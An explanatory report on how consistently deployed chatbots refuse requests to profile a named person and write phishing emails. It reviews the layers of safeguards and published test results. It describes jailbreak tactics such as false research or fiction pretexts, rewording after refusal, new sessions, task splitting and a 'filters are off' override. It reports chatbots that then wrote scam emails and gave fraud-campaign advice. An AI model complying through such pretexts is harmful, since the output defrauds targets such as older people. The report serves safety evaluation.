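# How reliably deployed language models refuse to research a named person and write phishing emails

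## What the requests are and what is meant to stop them

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone else, or invents a reason for writing, to get the recipient to click a link, make a payment or reveal information. Spear phishing targets one person and uses facts about that person. Both long predate large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, but a model can now do much of the research on the target and all of the writing. The companies that offer these models forbid this use and try to prevent it. Their success depends a good deal on how the user asks and through which product.

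### Two steps, both made of text

Spear phishing starts with reconnaissance, which means collecting public information about a target. Security workers also call this open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The next step is writing the message. An attack also needs other parts, such as a way to deliver the message and a way to collect stolen passwords. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 56 studies of phishing text from language models, leaves out those other parts because the text is what a language model contributes.

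An invented target might be the finance manager of a regional charity. Her employer's website gives her role, a conference programme lists a talk she gave, and a local news story names one of the charity's suppliers. A model with web search can gather this into a page of notes, then use them to write an email that seems to come from someone she would expect to hear from. Chen and colleagues divide such a message into four parts: a made-up situation or identity, an action for the recipient to take, some pressure to take it, and the link or other device that makes the action possible. Research on the target mostly supplies the made-up situation.

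Neither researching a person nor writing them a persuasive email looks criminal from the outside. Salespeople read up on prospects before calling, recruiters look into candidates, and journalists look into officials. All of them then write personal, persuasive emails asking strangers for something. The fraudster's email differs because its story is false and its link is harmful, but the fraudster need not tell the model either fact. Even an open request for a phishing email can be legitimate. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a security company that wants such emails to train the classifiers that protect its customers. A developer that blocked everything resembling spear phishing would therefore block a lot of office work and some security work as well. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and developers weigh this risk whenever they tighten a model's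 restrictions.

### The layers a request meets

A guardrail is any measure that keeps a deployed model from giving harmful help. The large developers use several at once, and each works from different information.

The first safeguard is the usage policy, a set of contract terms that clearly prohibits phishing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids Claude users to "generate content for fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion, phishing", and also forbids social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), which tracks changes to the terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists "Spam, phishing, or malware". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, do not name phishing, but their ban on "deceit,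 fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" plainly covers it. OpenAI does name phishing in its separate rules for ChatGPT agent, *Using Operator in line with our policies*.

The same companies have looser rules on researching a person. Google bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. OpenAI bars attempts to profile people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". Anthropic also forbids tracking without consent, but it bans compiling a dossier only where the aim is to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target", and it exempts journalism that has no such aim. On a plain reading, a single summary of the finance manager's job, talks and suppliers breaks none of these general rules unless someone intends to use it against her. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* comes closer to a ban. It forbids customers to have an agent,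 which is a model that uses tools such as web search or email over many steps, build profiles from people's "sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances".

A policy detects nothing by itself. It gives the company grounds to close an account, and it guides the people who train the model.

The model's trained behaviour is the first layer that works on the request itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that helps decide which traits to train into Claude, so that it declines to help with harmful illegal activity and recognises attempts to create fraudulent content. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it aims for in its *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version ranks instructions: root rules that nobody can override, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from the developer of an application, then those of the user, then soft defaults.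 Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on October 29, 2026, when it regrouped the guidance around five values, including harm minimization.

The model can use only the conversation and whatever its tools return, and it cannot check who is typing. OpenAI notes that when another company's software calls the model, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate end user or what that person will do with the reply. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 version of the document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, so the published rules are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how its models behave.

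The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's developers place ahead of the user's words. They write it before the user arrives, so it contains nothing about the particular request, but it does describe the kind of product the model is working in. That description can narrow the model's behaviour, as when a retailer's support assistant is told to discuss only deliveries. It can presumably make the model more permissive too, since a request for background on a named stranger is normal in a tool for sales teams. Anthropic can also add instructions to Claude's system prompt on the spot to steer the reply when one of its filters detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

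Those safety filters are separate classifiers that read prompts or replies and flag or block the harmful ones. Anthropic's are themselves Claude models, prompted or specially trained for this, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without costing too much or interfering with harmless use. OpenAI has added classifiers that work from a model's internal activity. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes improvements in handling context from more than one conversation.

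A filter for hacking may not cover fraud by email. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware code, mass data theft, exploiting software flaws and building attack tools as examples of what the company's cyber filters block. Phishing emails are not among the examples. Other filters may catch them, but outsiders can't tell from that list how many.

Account monitoring comes last, usually after the model has replied, and draws on the most information. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Forty polite emails to forty finance managers would be an example. Its investigators also compare account activity with outside reports and findings from hacker forums. Penalties range from a warning to loss of the account. Google combines automated systems with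 human review, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes notices, restrictions for repeated violations and a right of appeal. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that had used ChatGPT for scam scripts and impersonation, which prevents further use but does not affect messages already sent.

Monitoring also affects the earlier layers, since Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Monitoring depends on records, but Anthropic has agreed to retain no data for some business customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals looser filters, generally requires members to allow retention so that the company can watch for misuse.

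### Refusal and safe completion

A refusal is a reply that declines the harmful part of a request. For some years developers mostly trained models either to comply in full or to decline outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from this. A model trained that way judges the intent that the wording suggests, so it does well against openly malicious requests but can fail when the user hides the purpose. OpenAI's alternative judges the reply instead, and the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and omits usable detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and offers something else.

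Training then rewards each reply with the product of two scores, both between 0 and 1:

*r = h × s*

Here *s* is how well the reply keeps to the safety rules, and *h* is how helpful it is, counting indirect help such as a good alternative. With invented numbers, a finished phishing email might be very helpful to the person who asked (*h* = 0.9), but with *s* = 0 its reward is 0. A curt refusal is safe and nearly useless, so *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 give a reward of 0.1. A reply that declines to write the email and offers to draft a fraud warning for staff might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, which gives the highest reward of the three, 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

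Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. In a controlled comparison, it made replies safer when a request could serve good or bad ends, but made little difference to safety when the request was openly malicious. OpenAI used it in GPT-5 and, in September 2025, changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to match, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the firm refusal and presents a way to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests a model declines.

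It is less clear how much safe completion helps against spear phishing. It suits subjects such as virology, where an overview is harmless and the danger lies in the detail. It can also suit reconnaissance, since a model can give a person's public job title and withhold their home address, but the job title may be all the attacker needs. A request for an email is even harder to answer in part. A friendly note about last month's conference has no general version, and if the note contains nothing alarming, judging the output gives as little reason to object as judging the user's intent. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should still refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

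### App, API and open weights

Which layers are present depends on how the user reaches the model. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, one company runs everything. An API (application programming interface) lets another business build its own product by having its software send text to the model and use the replies. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customize models on their own infrastructure.

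| Layer | Consumer app | API | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Binds the user | Binds the business and its end users | Any terms are hard to enforce |
| Trained behaviour | Present | Present | Present at download, but the operator can retrain the model |
| System prompt | The developer writes it | Mostly the business writes it | The operator writes it |
| Safety filters | The developer runs them | The developer runs them and the business can add more | None unless the operator adds them |
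| Account monitoring | Covers the user's account | Covers the business's account, with less on the person behind it | None by the developer |

A test result therefore depends on how the model was accessed as well as on which model was tested. Researchers who test a model through an API may encounter different instructions and filters from people using the app of the same name, and a hosted model's refusals are weak evidence that a downloaded one will refuse.

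### What the tests measure

Most tests send a model a set of harmful requests and grade the replies. The harmless response rate is the share of requests for which the reply gave no harmful help. The attack success rate is the share for which the model gave the harmful help requested. The two add up to 100% if graders put every reply in one group or the other. The refusal rate counts only the requests the model declined, so it is often lower than the harmless response rate. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for phishing emails, declines 70, answers 15 with general advice on how such fraud works, and writes 15 emails. Its refusal rate is 70%, its harmless response rate 85% and its attack success rate 15%. As safe completion spreads and models give more harmless answers instead of declining, refusal rates can fall without guardrails getting weaker.

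Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber requests designed to defeat the safeguards, compared with 59% for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on one sort of hacking request, but it doesn't measure how reliably Astra refuses phishing requests. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it intends in the long run. Measuring that over-refusal requires a separate test set of legitimate requests, because a refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't capture it.

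A single-turn test consists of one request and one reply, while a multi-turn test covers a whole conversation, in which the user can rephrase, add context or make the request gradually. Developers publish many of their own results in a system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a new model. Trials on people measure how well model-written test emails work by their click-through rate, the share of recipients who opened the link.

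### Three senses of "reliably"

A guardrail works in the least demanding sense if it stops a user who is open about a bad purpose, naming the target and saying that the email is meant to trick her. The text of the request contains everything the guardrail's layers need to detect that purpose, and a single-turn test is enough to check whether they stop it. Developers' rules are also strictest in this case. Anthropic prohibits any request "with stated malicious intent", even from the vetted professionals in its Cyber Verification Program.

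A guardrail has a harder time stopping a casual liar, who supplies a pretext, a false or missing statement of purpose that makes a harmful request look legitimate, such as a staff training exercise or a sales campaign. Inventing one takes no skill and a few seconds. The model cannot check the story, and real trainers and salespeople use the same words, so refusing more of these requests risks refusing some legitimate ones. Tests of how well a guardrail stops casual liars submit the same request with and without the pretext and compare the results.

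After a refusal, a persistent attacker may reword the request, spread it over a long conversation, or use task splitting, which means dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Single-turn tests miss most of this. Account-wide monitoring and filters that use context from several conversations have the best chance of catching it, but the attacker may have more than one account. Anthropic's policy explicitly forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection. The attacker can also switch from a hosted model to a downloaded open-weight one. The developer's only remaining layer of defence is then the model's trained behaviour, which the attacker can train away.

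## Outside tests of requests for phishing emails

Since 2023, outside testers have repeatedly got phishing emails from chatbots that had refused to write them by rewording the request. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) got past the safety measures of the time with basic changes to the prompt. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hazell generated, but did not send, emails aimed at more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, and that Roy and colleagues (2024) later got phishing emails and websites from four commercial models. In a small consumer test described in Which?'s *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams*, ChatGPT at first refused to write a fake PayPal email, but the testers found it easy to get scam messages from both ChatGPT and Google's Bard once they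 changed their approach. The developers have since replaced these early models.

### Declared fraud and recast requests

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, reporters asked six consumer chatbots for emails that would deceive older Americans: xAI's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Grok wrote a fake charity appeal on request, with a warning not to use it in the real world. The other five mostly refused when the aim was clearly fraud, but all five wrote deceptive emails after mild pressure or a simple pretext, such as research on phishing or a novel about a scam operation.

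Chatbots sometimes complied after very little pressure. GPT-5, then the new model behind ChatGPT, first declined on the grounds that the email would be a scam and could do real harm. It complied when the tester asked again politely, and it described the results as ethical fundraising emails for a fictional charity. Meta AI declined twice, then complied when the reporter repeated that the emails were for a novel. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek at first refused to write fake messages from the US tax authority or large banks, then wrote them when the reporter mentioned research. Those four chatbots also gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish.

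According to Chen and colleagues, a claimed role or research purpose still works because it presents the harmful request as one task in a plausible piece of work, so the request no longer looks like an open breach of the rules. This accounts for cases where the model receives the pretext at the start, but it accounts less well for conversations in which a chatbot had already refused, because the model could still read the original request when the user gave the new explanation. A cautious person would find an excuse less convincing after a refusal than before one. But a real researcher whose request had failed would also explain its purpose, so a model that ignored every late explanation would turn away some honest users.

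DeepSeek failed in another way. Fred Heiding, the Harvard phishing researcher who worked with Reuters, told it that its safety filters were off and that it should refuse nothing. In the reasoning it displays to users, DeepSeek first rejected writing a phishing email, then wavered, and finally treated the instruction not to refuse as binding. Heiding had offered no legitimate purpose for the email. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its root rules above users' instructions, and a model that followed such a ranking would have disregarded Heiding's claim.

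### Different answers to the same request

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter entered the same request in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI were similarly inconsistent with a request on behalf of a novelist, while Claude and Gemini refused it every time. Gemini refused to help one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher but helped another who made a similar request the same day.

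Some of this variation arises because a language model draws each word from a set of probabilities, so two runs of the same request can begin differently and end in opposite decisions. The Gemini case may have another cause, since the two journalists used similar but not identical wording. Either way, an attacker who meets a refusal loses only a few minutes by opening a new session. A tester who records one reply per request may record a refusal when the model would have complied on the next run.

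Reuters showed that people with no special tools could get deceptive emails from all six products. Its reporters created several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive for a trial on 108 older volunteers. Reuters did not publish a failure rate or the number of requests and refusals, so its article does not show how many attempts an ordinary user would need or how much that number differs between products.

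Google was the only company to report a change. It told Reuters that some of Gemini's replies had violated its policies and that it had added safeguards, which it declined to describe. Anthropic said phishing violates its usage policy and that it may suspend or close accounts when it detects violations. Meta called the problem "an industry-wide challenge" and said it keeps testing its products. OpenAI declined to comment on the GPT-5 results, but a spokeswoman said the company relies on several layers of safety and that its investigators cut off violators. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

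Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that the built-in defences against fraud were "deeply imperfect", rejecting legitimate requests and answering illegitimate ones. He attributed this partly to competition, because a company that refuses too much may lose users to one that refuses less. That commercial motive would make pretexts hard to deal with, since liars imitate the legitimate requests that companies least want to refuse.

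### A fixed set of 240 requests

Heiding also took part in the one outside test that gave several leading models the same fixed set of phishing requests. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They sent each model forty requests, ten in each of four categories, for a total of 240 interactions. People wrote the initial prompts, and a Grok model produced variations on them.

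| Category | What the request contained | Is compliance a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct phishing | An open request for a phishing email, with no justification | Usually |
| Claimed authority | A request presented as institutional research | Arguable, since real researchers ask for the same thing |
| No context | A request for a message useful in a scam, with no criminal purpose stated | Often not |
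| Safety turned off | A claim that the filters are disabled, followed by the request | Yes if the claim changed the answer |

Heiding and Lermen used each model through its API and did not change the system messages. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, to 0.7. They asked for emails targeting older people as a group, so the experiment tested whether models would write phishing emails, but not whether they would write spear-phishing emails built on facts about a named person.

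Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged from each request and reply whether the tested model had complied. A phishing email counted as compliance even if it came with a note that it was for education only. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined, gave advice on avoiding fraud instead, or was too vague to be useful. Errors had a separate label. The refusal rate is therefore closer to the share of harmless replies than to the share of outright refusals.

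Claude and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories, and some models refused almost no requests in some categories. Heiding and Lermen argue that this level of protection is insufficient because a user can easily repeat a request or change it slightly.

### What should count as a failure

The "no context" requests are the weakest part of that case. One type, which made no mention of a crime, was for an urgent message in which a relative appeals for money. A fraudster could use such a message, but so could a novelist, a bank warning its customers, or someone who really needs help from their family.

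These requests are still a useful test of what a fraudster can get by leaving out the purpose, which is the easiest pretext. The result is best read as a measure of how exposed people are to misuse rather than a count of broken guardrails, because a guardrail that works from the text alone cannot tell honest users from dishonest ones.

The claimed-authority requests raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI accepts that some requests for phishing emails are legitimate, so a model that complies when a user claims to be a university researcher may be doing roughly what its developer intended. Developers could reasonably answer that a claim nobody can check should not be enough to obtain a finished email aimed at pensioners, and that real researchers can apply for special access, such as through Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals. Whether compliance is a failure depends on what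 the developer has promised and on whether honest researchers have another way to get what they need.

The requests that claimed the filters were off also differ from one another. The example that Heiding and Lermen print asks for a message to older people about their health cover and does not mention fraud. A model might have written that message because of the claim, or might have written it anyway. Sending each request both with and without the claim would have shown whether the claim made a difference.

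These doubts matter because Heiding and Lermen's main result counts a model if it reaches 70% in any one of the four categories, including the one with no stated purpose. Requests with no stated purpose probably don't account for the whole result, since they also single out jailbreaks and explicit attempts to override safety as serious threats. But the 70% figure alone doesn't show that a model wrote phishing emails for users who admitted to fraud.

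The experiment also had no matching set of legitimate requests, so a model that refused every request to write to an older person would have ranked first. Claude and GPT-5 may have been better at telling fraud from honest work, or they may have refused more requests of both kinds.

### Ten requests to a category

Each category has ten requests, so one changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. For a result of seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 89%. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, because variations on the same initial prompts provide less information than requests written separately. Each model also answered each request only once, so the test could not measure the inconsistency that Reuters found.

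Reporting the worst of four categories biases the result upward. If a model really complied half the time in every category, it would have about a 17% chance of giving seven or more compliant replies out of ten in any one category, but about a 53% chance of doing so in at least one of the four, which is enough to be described as "at least 70%". Under the same assumption, all four models would reach that level by luck only about 8% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that these models had serious weaknesses than of how large any one model's weakness was.

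Testing through the API also limits the result, since the same model might do better or worse in a consumer app. Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that they tested only in English and at a single point in time. The language limit matters because they argue that these models let fraudsters write fluently in languages they do not speak.

The grader came from the same family as one of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and might have graded that model's replies more leniently or more strictly than the others. A Grok model wrote the variations of the requests, which could have made Grok 4 more or less likely to refuse them. Heiding and Lermen report that their grader correctly handled replies with disclaimers and indirect refusals, but they do not report how often it agreed with a human reader.

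Later work on grading shows why that figure would be useful. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared several model graders on 152 replies that its reference labels marked as compliant with a harmful request. A small Llama model identified 8 of them, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b identified 151. Replies to requests set in fiction were especially hard to grade. A much larger Llama model identified only 2 of the 26 compliant replies in that group. Three scoring decisions made after the labelling also raised the measured non-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5 from 42.3% to 58.7%, although its replies had not changed.

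Those comparisons used harmful requests in general, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may well grade better than the weak models did. Heiding and Lermen also told their grader that an educational label does not excuse a phishing email, which guards against one mistake. The real compliance rates were higher than they reported if the grader missed compliant replies, and lower if it treated innocent messages in the no-context category as phishing. A human check of even sixty of the 240 replies would have shown which error was more common.

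### Which developers did better

Heiding and Lermen sent the same requests to all six models, which allows a rough comparison. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were harder to misuse than those of Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The gap between the two groups was wide enough to take seriously, but ten requests per category are too few to rank the developers within each group reliably.

The Reuters results partly match this. Claude consistently refused the request made on behalf of a novelist, and it was not among the four chatbots that wrote fake tax and bank messages. But ChatGPT did write them, and the reporters had little trouble getting phishing emails from GPT-5, one of the two most resistant models in the other experiment. Both results can be right, because the reporters kept talking after a refusal, whereas Heiding and Lermen recorded one reply to one request. A model that nearly always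 refuses at first may still comply on the second try. The reporters also used the app, with whatever instructions and filters it had at the time.

Gemini's results differ in the opposite direction. Its model was in the weaker group in the fixed test, but the chatbot consistently refused the novelist pretext that ChatGPT and Meta AI sometimes accepted. It had written a phishing email when a reporter simply asked for one. A product's rank evidently depends on the pretext used. The two tests are also not independent, because Heiding worked on both and the research was a collaboration with Reuters.

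### Models released in 2026

The developers have since replaced the models in both tests. No outside test of phishing requests is known for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same is true of somewhat older 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although researchers have tested those on other kinds of request.

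Researchers have continued to study phishing, but mostly to answer questions other than whether models refuse. Chen and colleagues list seven studies from 2026 in their review and label none of them a test of refusals. The newest target model named in their table of attack methods is Gemini 2.5 Flash. *GuardPhish* (2026) concerns the abuse of open-weight models, a separate problem from the guardrails of a hosted product.

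Czybik and colleagues ran the largest of the recent experiments on personalised phishing but reported no refusal rates. They assumed that an attacker would avoid hosted services to stay unnoticed, so they ran small open-weight models on their own hardware. For the final email, they asked for an appealing, professional message with a link and never called it phishing, so the models had little reason to refuse.

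The researchers used one hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in supporting roles. It wrote three generic phishing emails on the first attempt after they explained that the emails were for awareness training. It also generated fictional people and matching phishing emails, which the researchers used to train a smaller model. GPT-4o's reply to the first request should not be scored as a failure, because the explanation was true and the university had approved the exercise, but a fraudster could have given the same explanation.

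*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) came closest to testing hosted models on emails to real individuals. The researchers used five models to generate 17,916 personalised emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram accounts, and sent none of them. Three models were commercial (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4) and two were open-weight (Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B). They note that commercial models typically block explicit phishing requests, but that light rewording reliably got around this. All five models were old by the time the study appeared.

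Gemini produced 1,423 emails and Gemma 5,045, but these counts are not a reliable ranking of the models' guardrails. The researchers had told every model to abstain when it lacked enough context about the person, so a model with a low count may have abstained for lack of information rather than refused to write phishing emails.

A result on phishing websites can be misread in a similar way. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to imitate the login pages of well-known brands, using twelve ways of rewriting the request and leaving the word "phishing" out of their prompts to commercial models. They report that 96.2% of the outputs that got past the safeguards displayed as working pages. This figure does not measure the share of requests that got past the safeguards.

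Their results suggest why guardrails on strong hosted models matter even though uncensored models are available. Between 86.3% and 94.1% of GPT-4.1's pages, depending on the set-up, could collect and store a victim's login details, while uncensored models rarely exceeded 45.4%. An attacker who has to switch to an uncensored model may therefore have a worse tool, at least for building websites. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) also examines what models can produce, and deliberately leaves out full details of how to overcome their safety features.

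Broad refusal tests cover newer models, but a model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how it would treat a phishing request, because results differ so much between categories of harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected about 200 replies each from models including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, across fourteen categories. Pooled across models, the rate of non-compliance was about 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice.

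*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested consumer products through long conversations in May and June 2026, which avoids two limits of the 240-request experiment. About one attack in three produced harmful content. When the researchers put one request to all four products, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. The audit covered the harms addressed by Canada's online safety law, so the order might be different for email fraud.

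There is also some evidence that changing how a request is framed still reduces refusals in models from 2026. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 would write deliberately fallacious arguments. When the request presented the task as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. The subject of the argument mattered far less than the framing. Across nine subject areas, refusal rates varied by 16 percentage points for Claude, 5 for GPT and less than 1 for the other two. In at least 89% of the replies to coaching requests, the models pointed out the fallacy, much as Grok and Gemini had attached warnings to their phishing emails for Reuters. A fallacious argument is far less serious than a fraudulent email, and developers presumably train harder against fraud, so the same models may well be better at resisting a pretext for phishing.

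## Developers' own tests before release

Unlike outsiders, Anthropic and OpenAI can switch off their models' filters to see what the model does alone, send it thousands of requests, and do both before the public has access. The system cards in which they publish the results cover models from late 2026 and include a matching set of legitimate requests, both of which are missing from the outside tests of phishing requests. But the cards' headline figures pool many kinds of harm, and phishing is at most a small part of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI also made the models that were hardest to misuse in Heiding and Lermen's experiment, so the two companies' results are a poor guide to models from Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

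### How the tests work

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes several kinds of test of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic tested harmful requests with the production safeguards off, so the results apply to the shared model.

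Every request in the single-turn test is harmful or clearly breaks the usage policy. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A second set covers the same areas and languages with requests on sensitive subjects that are proper to answer. For phishing, a natural pair would be a request for a fake invoice email and a request from a charity's IT manager to explain how fake invoices fool people. Anthropic also has prompts with ambiguous context, where the right answer is less obvious.

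For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user and adapts each message to the tested model's last reply. The score, called the appropriate response rate, is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved properly throughout. A model that handled each turn properly 95% of the time, independently of the other turns, would get through only about 60% of ten-turn conversations without a mistake.

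In agent tests, developers give the model tools and grade both its actions and its words. An agent could send a fraudulent email and then decline to continue in its final message. A grader who saw only that message would count the run as a refusal.

### Harmless responses and over-refusals

Anthropic ran the single-turn tests on its new model and four earlier ones, first through the API with no system prompt and then with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app.

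| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there | 0.03% | Not offered there |

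Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five models on the API, but its rate on claude.ai was close to the highest. It refused the fewest legitimate requests in both settings.

Anthropic's samples were large. It gives a margin of ±0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 on the API and ±0.08 points on claude.ai. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, they correspond to roughly 3,600 and 28,000 independent replies. Heiding and Lermen had forty replies per model. But Anthropic's margins account only for chance, and even a large sample would be a poor guide to phishing if its requests were unlike those that fraudsters make.

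Fable 5.1's drop on the API also has little to do with fraud, as far as Anthropic has explained it. Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, and smaller parts came from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give closely related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures had discouraged drug use.

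A similar reply to a phishing request would decline to write the email but explain which details make such emails believable. A strict grader would fail that reply, though a lenient one might pass it. The attacker would still have to write the email or get another model to do it.

### What the average can hide

Anthropic's card has separate sections on child safety, mental health and election integrity, but not on fraud. The single-turn API failure rate averaged 5.33% across 16 policy areas, which doesn't rule out a much higher rate for phishing. If the areas had equal numbers of prompts, phishing made up one whole area, and every failure was in that area, the model would have failed on about 85% of phishing requests. That is very unlikely, since Anthropic describes failures in several other areas.

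The claude.ai figure is more informative. By the same calculation, the failure rate on phishing is at most 7.5%. Phishing probably shares an area with other kinds of fraud or hacking, and if it made up a quarter of that area, the maximum would rise to 30%. Even then, under these assumptions, the app's model and system prompt would stop most openly fraudulent requests for phishing emails.

The single-turn prompts are clearly harmful requests, so they mainly test whether a model refuses users who are open about a bad purpose, which is the least demanding test of reliability. A request for a friendly note about last month's conference, with no mention of fraud, probably wouldn't fit in that set. If Anthropic tests such requests at all, it more likely uses the ambiguous prompts or the long conversations.

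### The effect of the system prompt

The API and claude.ai columns show results for the same model, without and with a near-final version of the app's standing instructions. Neither test included the other production safeguards, such as real-time probes and later investigation of accounts. On these prompts, the instructions cut Fable 5.1's failures from about 53 to 5 in every thousand harmful requests, while the model refused only about 3 more legitimate requests in every thousand.

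Opus 5's failures fell from about 37 on the API to 15 in the app. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API but better in the app.

A company that builds a product on the API may leave safety instructions out of its system prompt. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic encourages these companies to include them. A fraudster with an API account has no reason to add them, so the API result is more relevant to that attacker, together with whatever filters and account monitoring Anthropic applies.

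The system prompt's benefit also varies by subject. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, it was especially helpful on suicide and self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. Fable 5.1's appropriate response rate rose from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm, and from 84% to 100% on child safety. In these areas a short instruction can describe what the model should watch for, because the subject itself is a warning sign. An instruction to watch for fraud would presumably help less when the user wants an ordinary-looking business email.

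### Excuses in long conversations

Test results on suicide and self-harm also show how much a single-turn test can miss. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single requests in that area but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations. The two scores measure somewhat different things, and Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores across subjects because each subject has its own grading rules. The 39-point gap does not predict a similar gap for phishing, but it does make a high single-turn score weak evidence of how a model will behave in a longer conversation.

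Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts, and their comments are more relevant to phishing than the averages. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed somewhat easier to persuade than Mythos 5 with explanations that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. In a separate automated audit, the model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

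Reuters reporters used the same kinds of pretext to get phishing emails in 2025. Anthropic's reviewers did not find the weaknesses pervasive, and the claude.ai system prompt partly corrected them. The reviewers did not report on phishing specifically, but their comments are good evidence that pretexts remained a problem for Claude in September 2026, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product.

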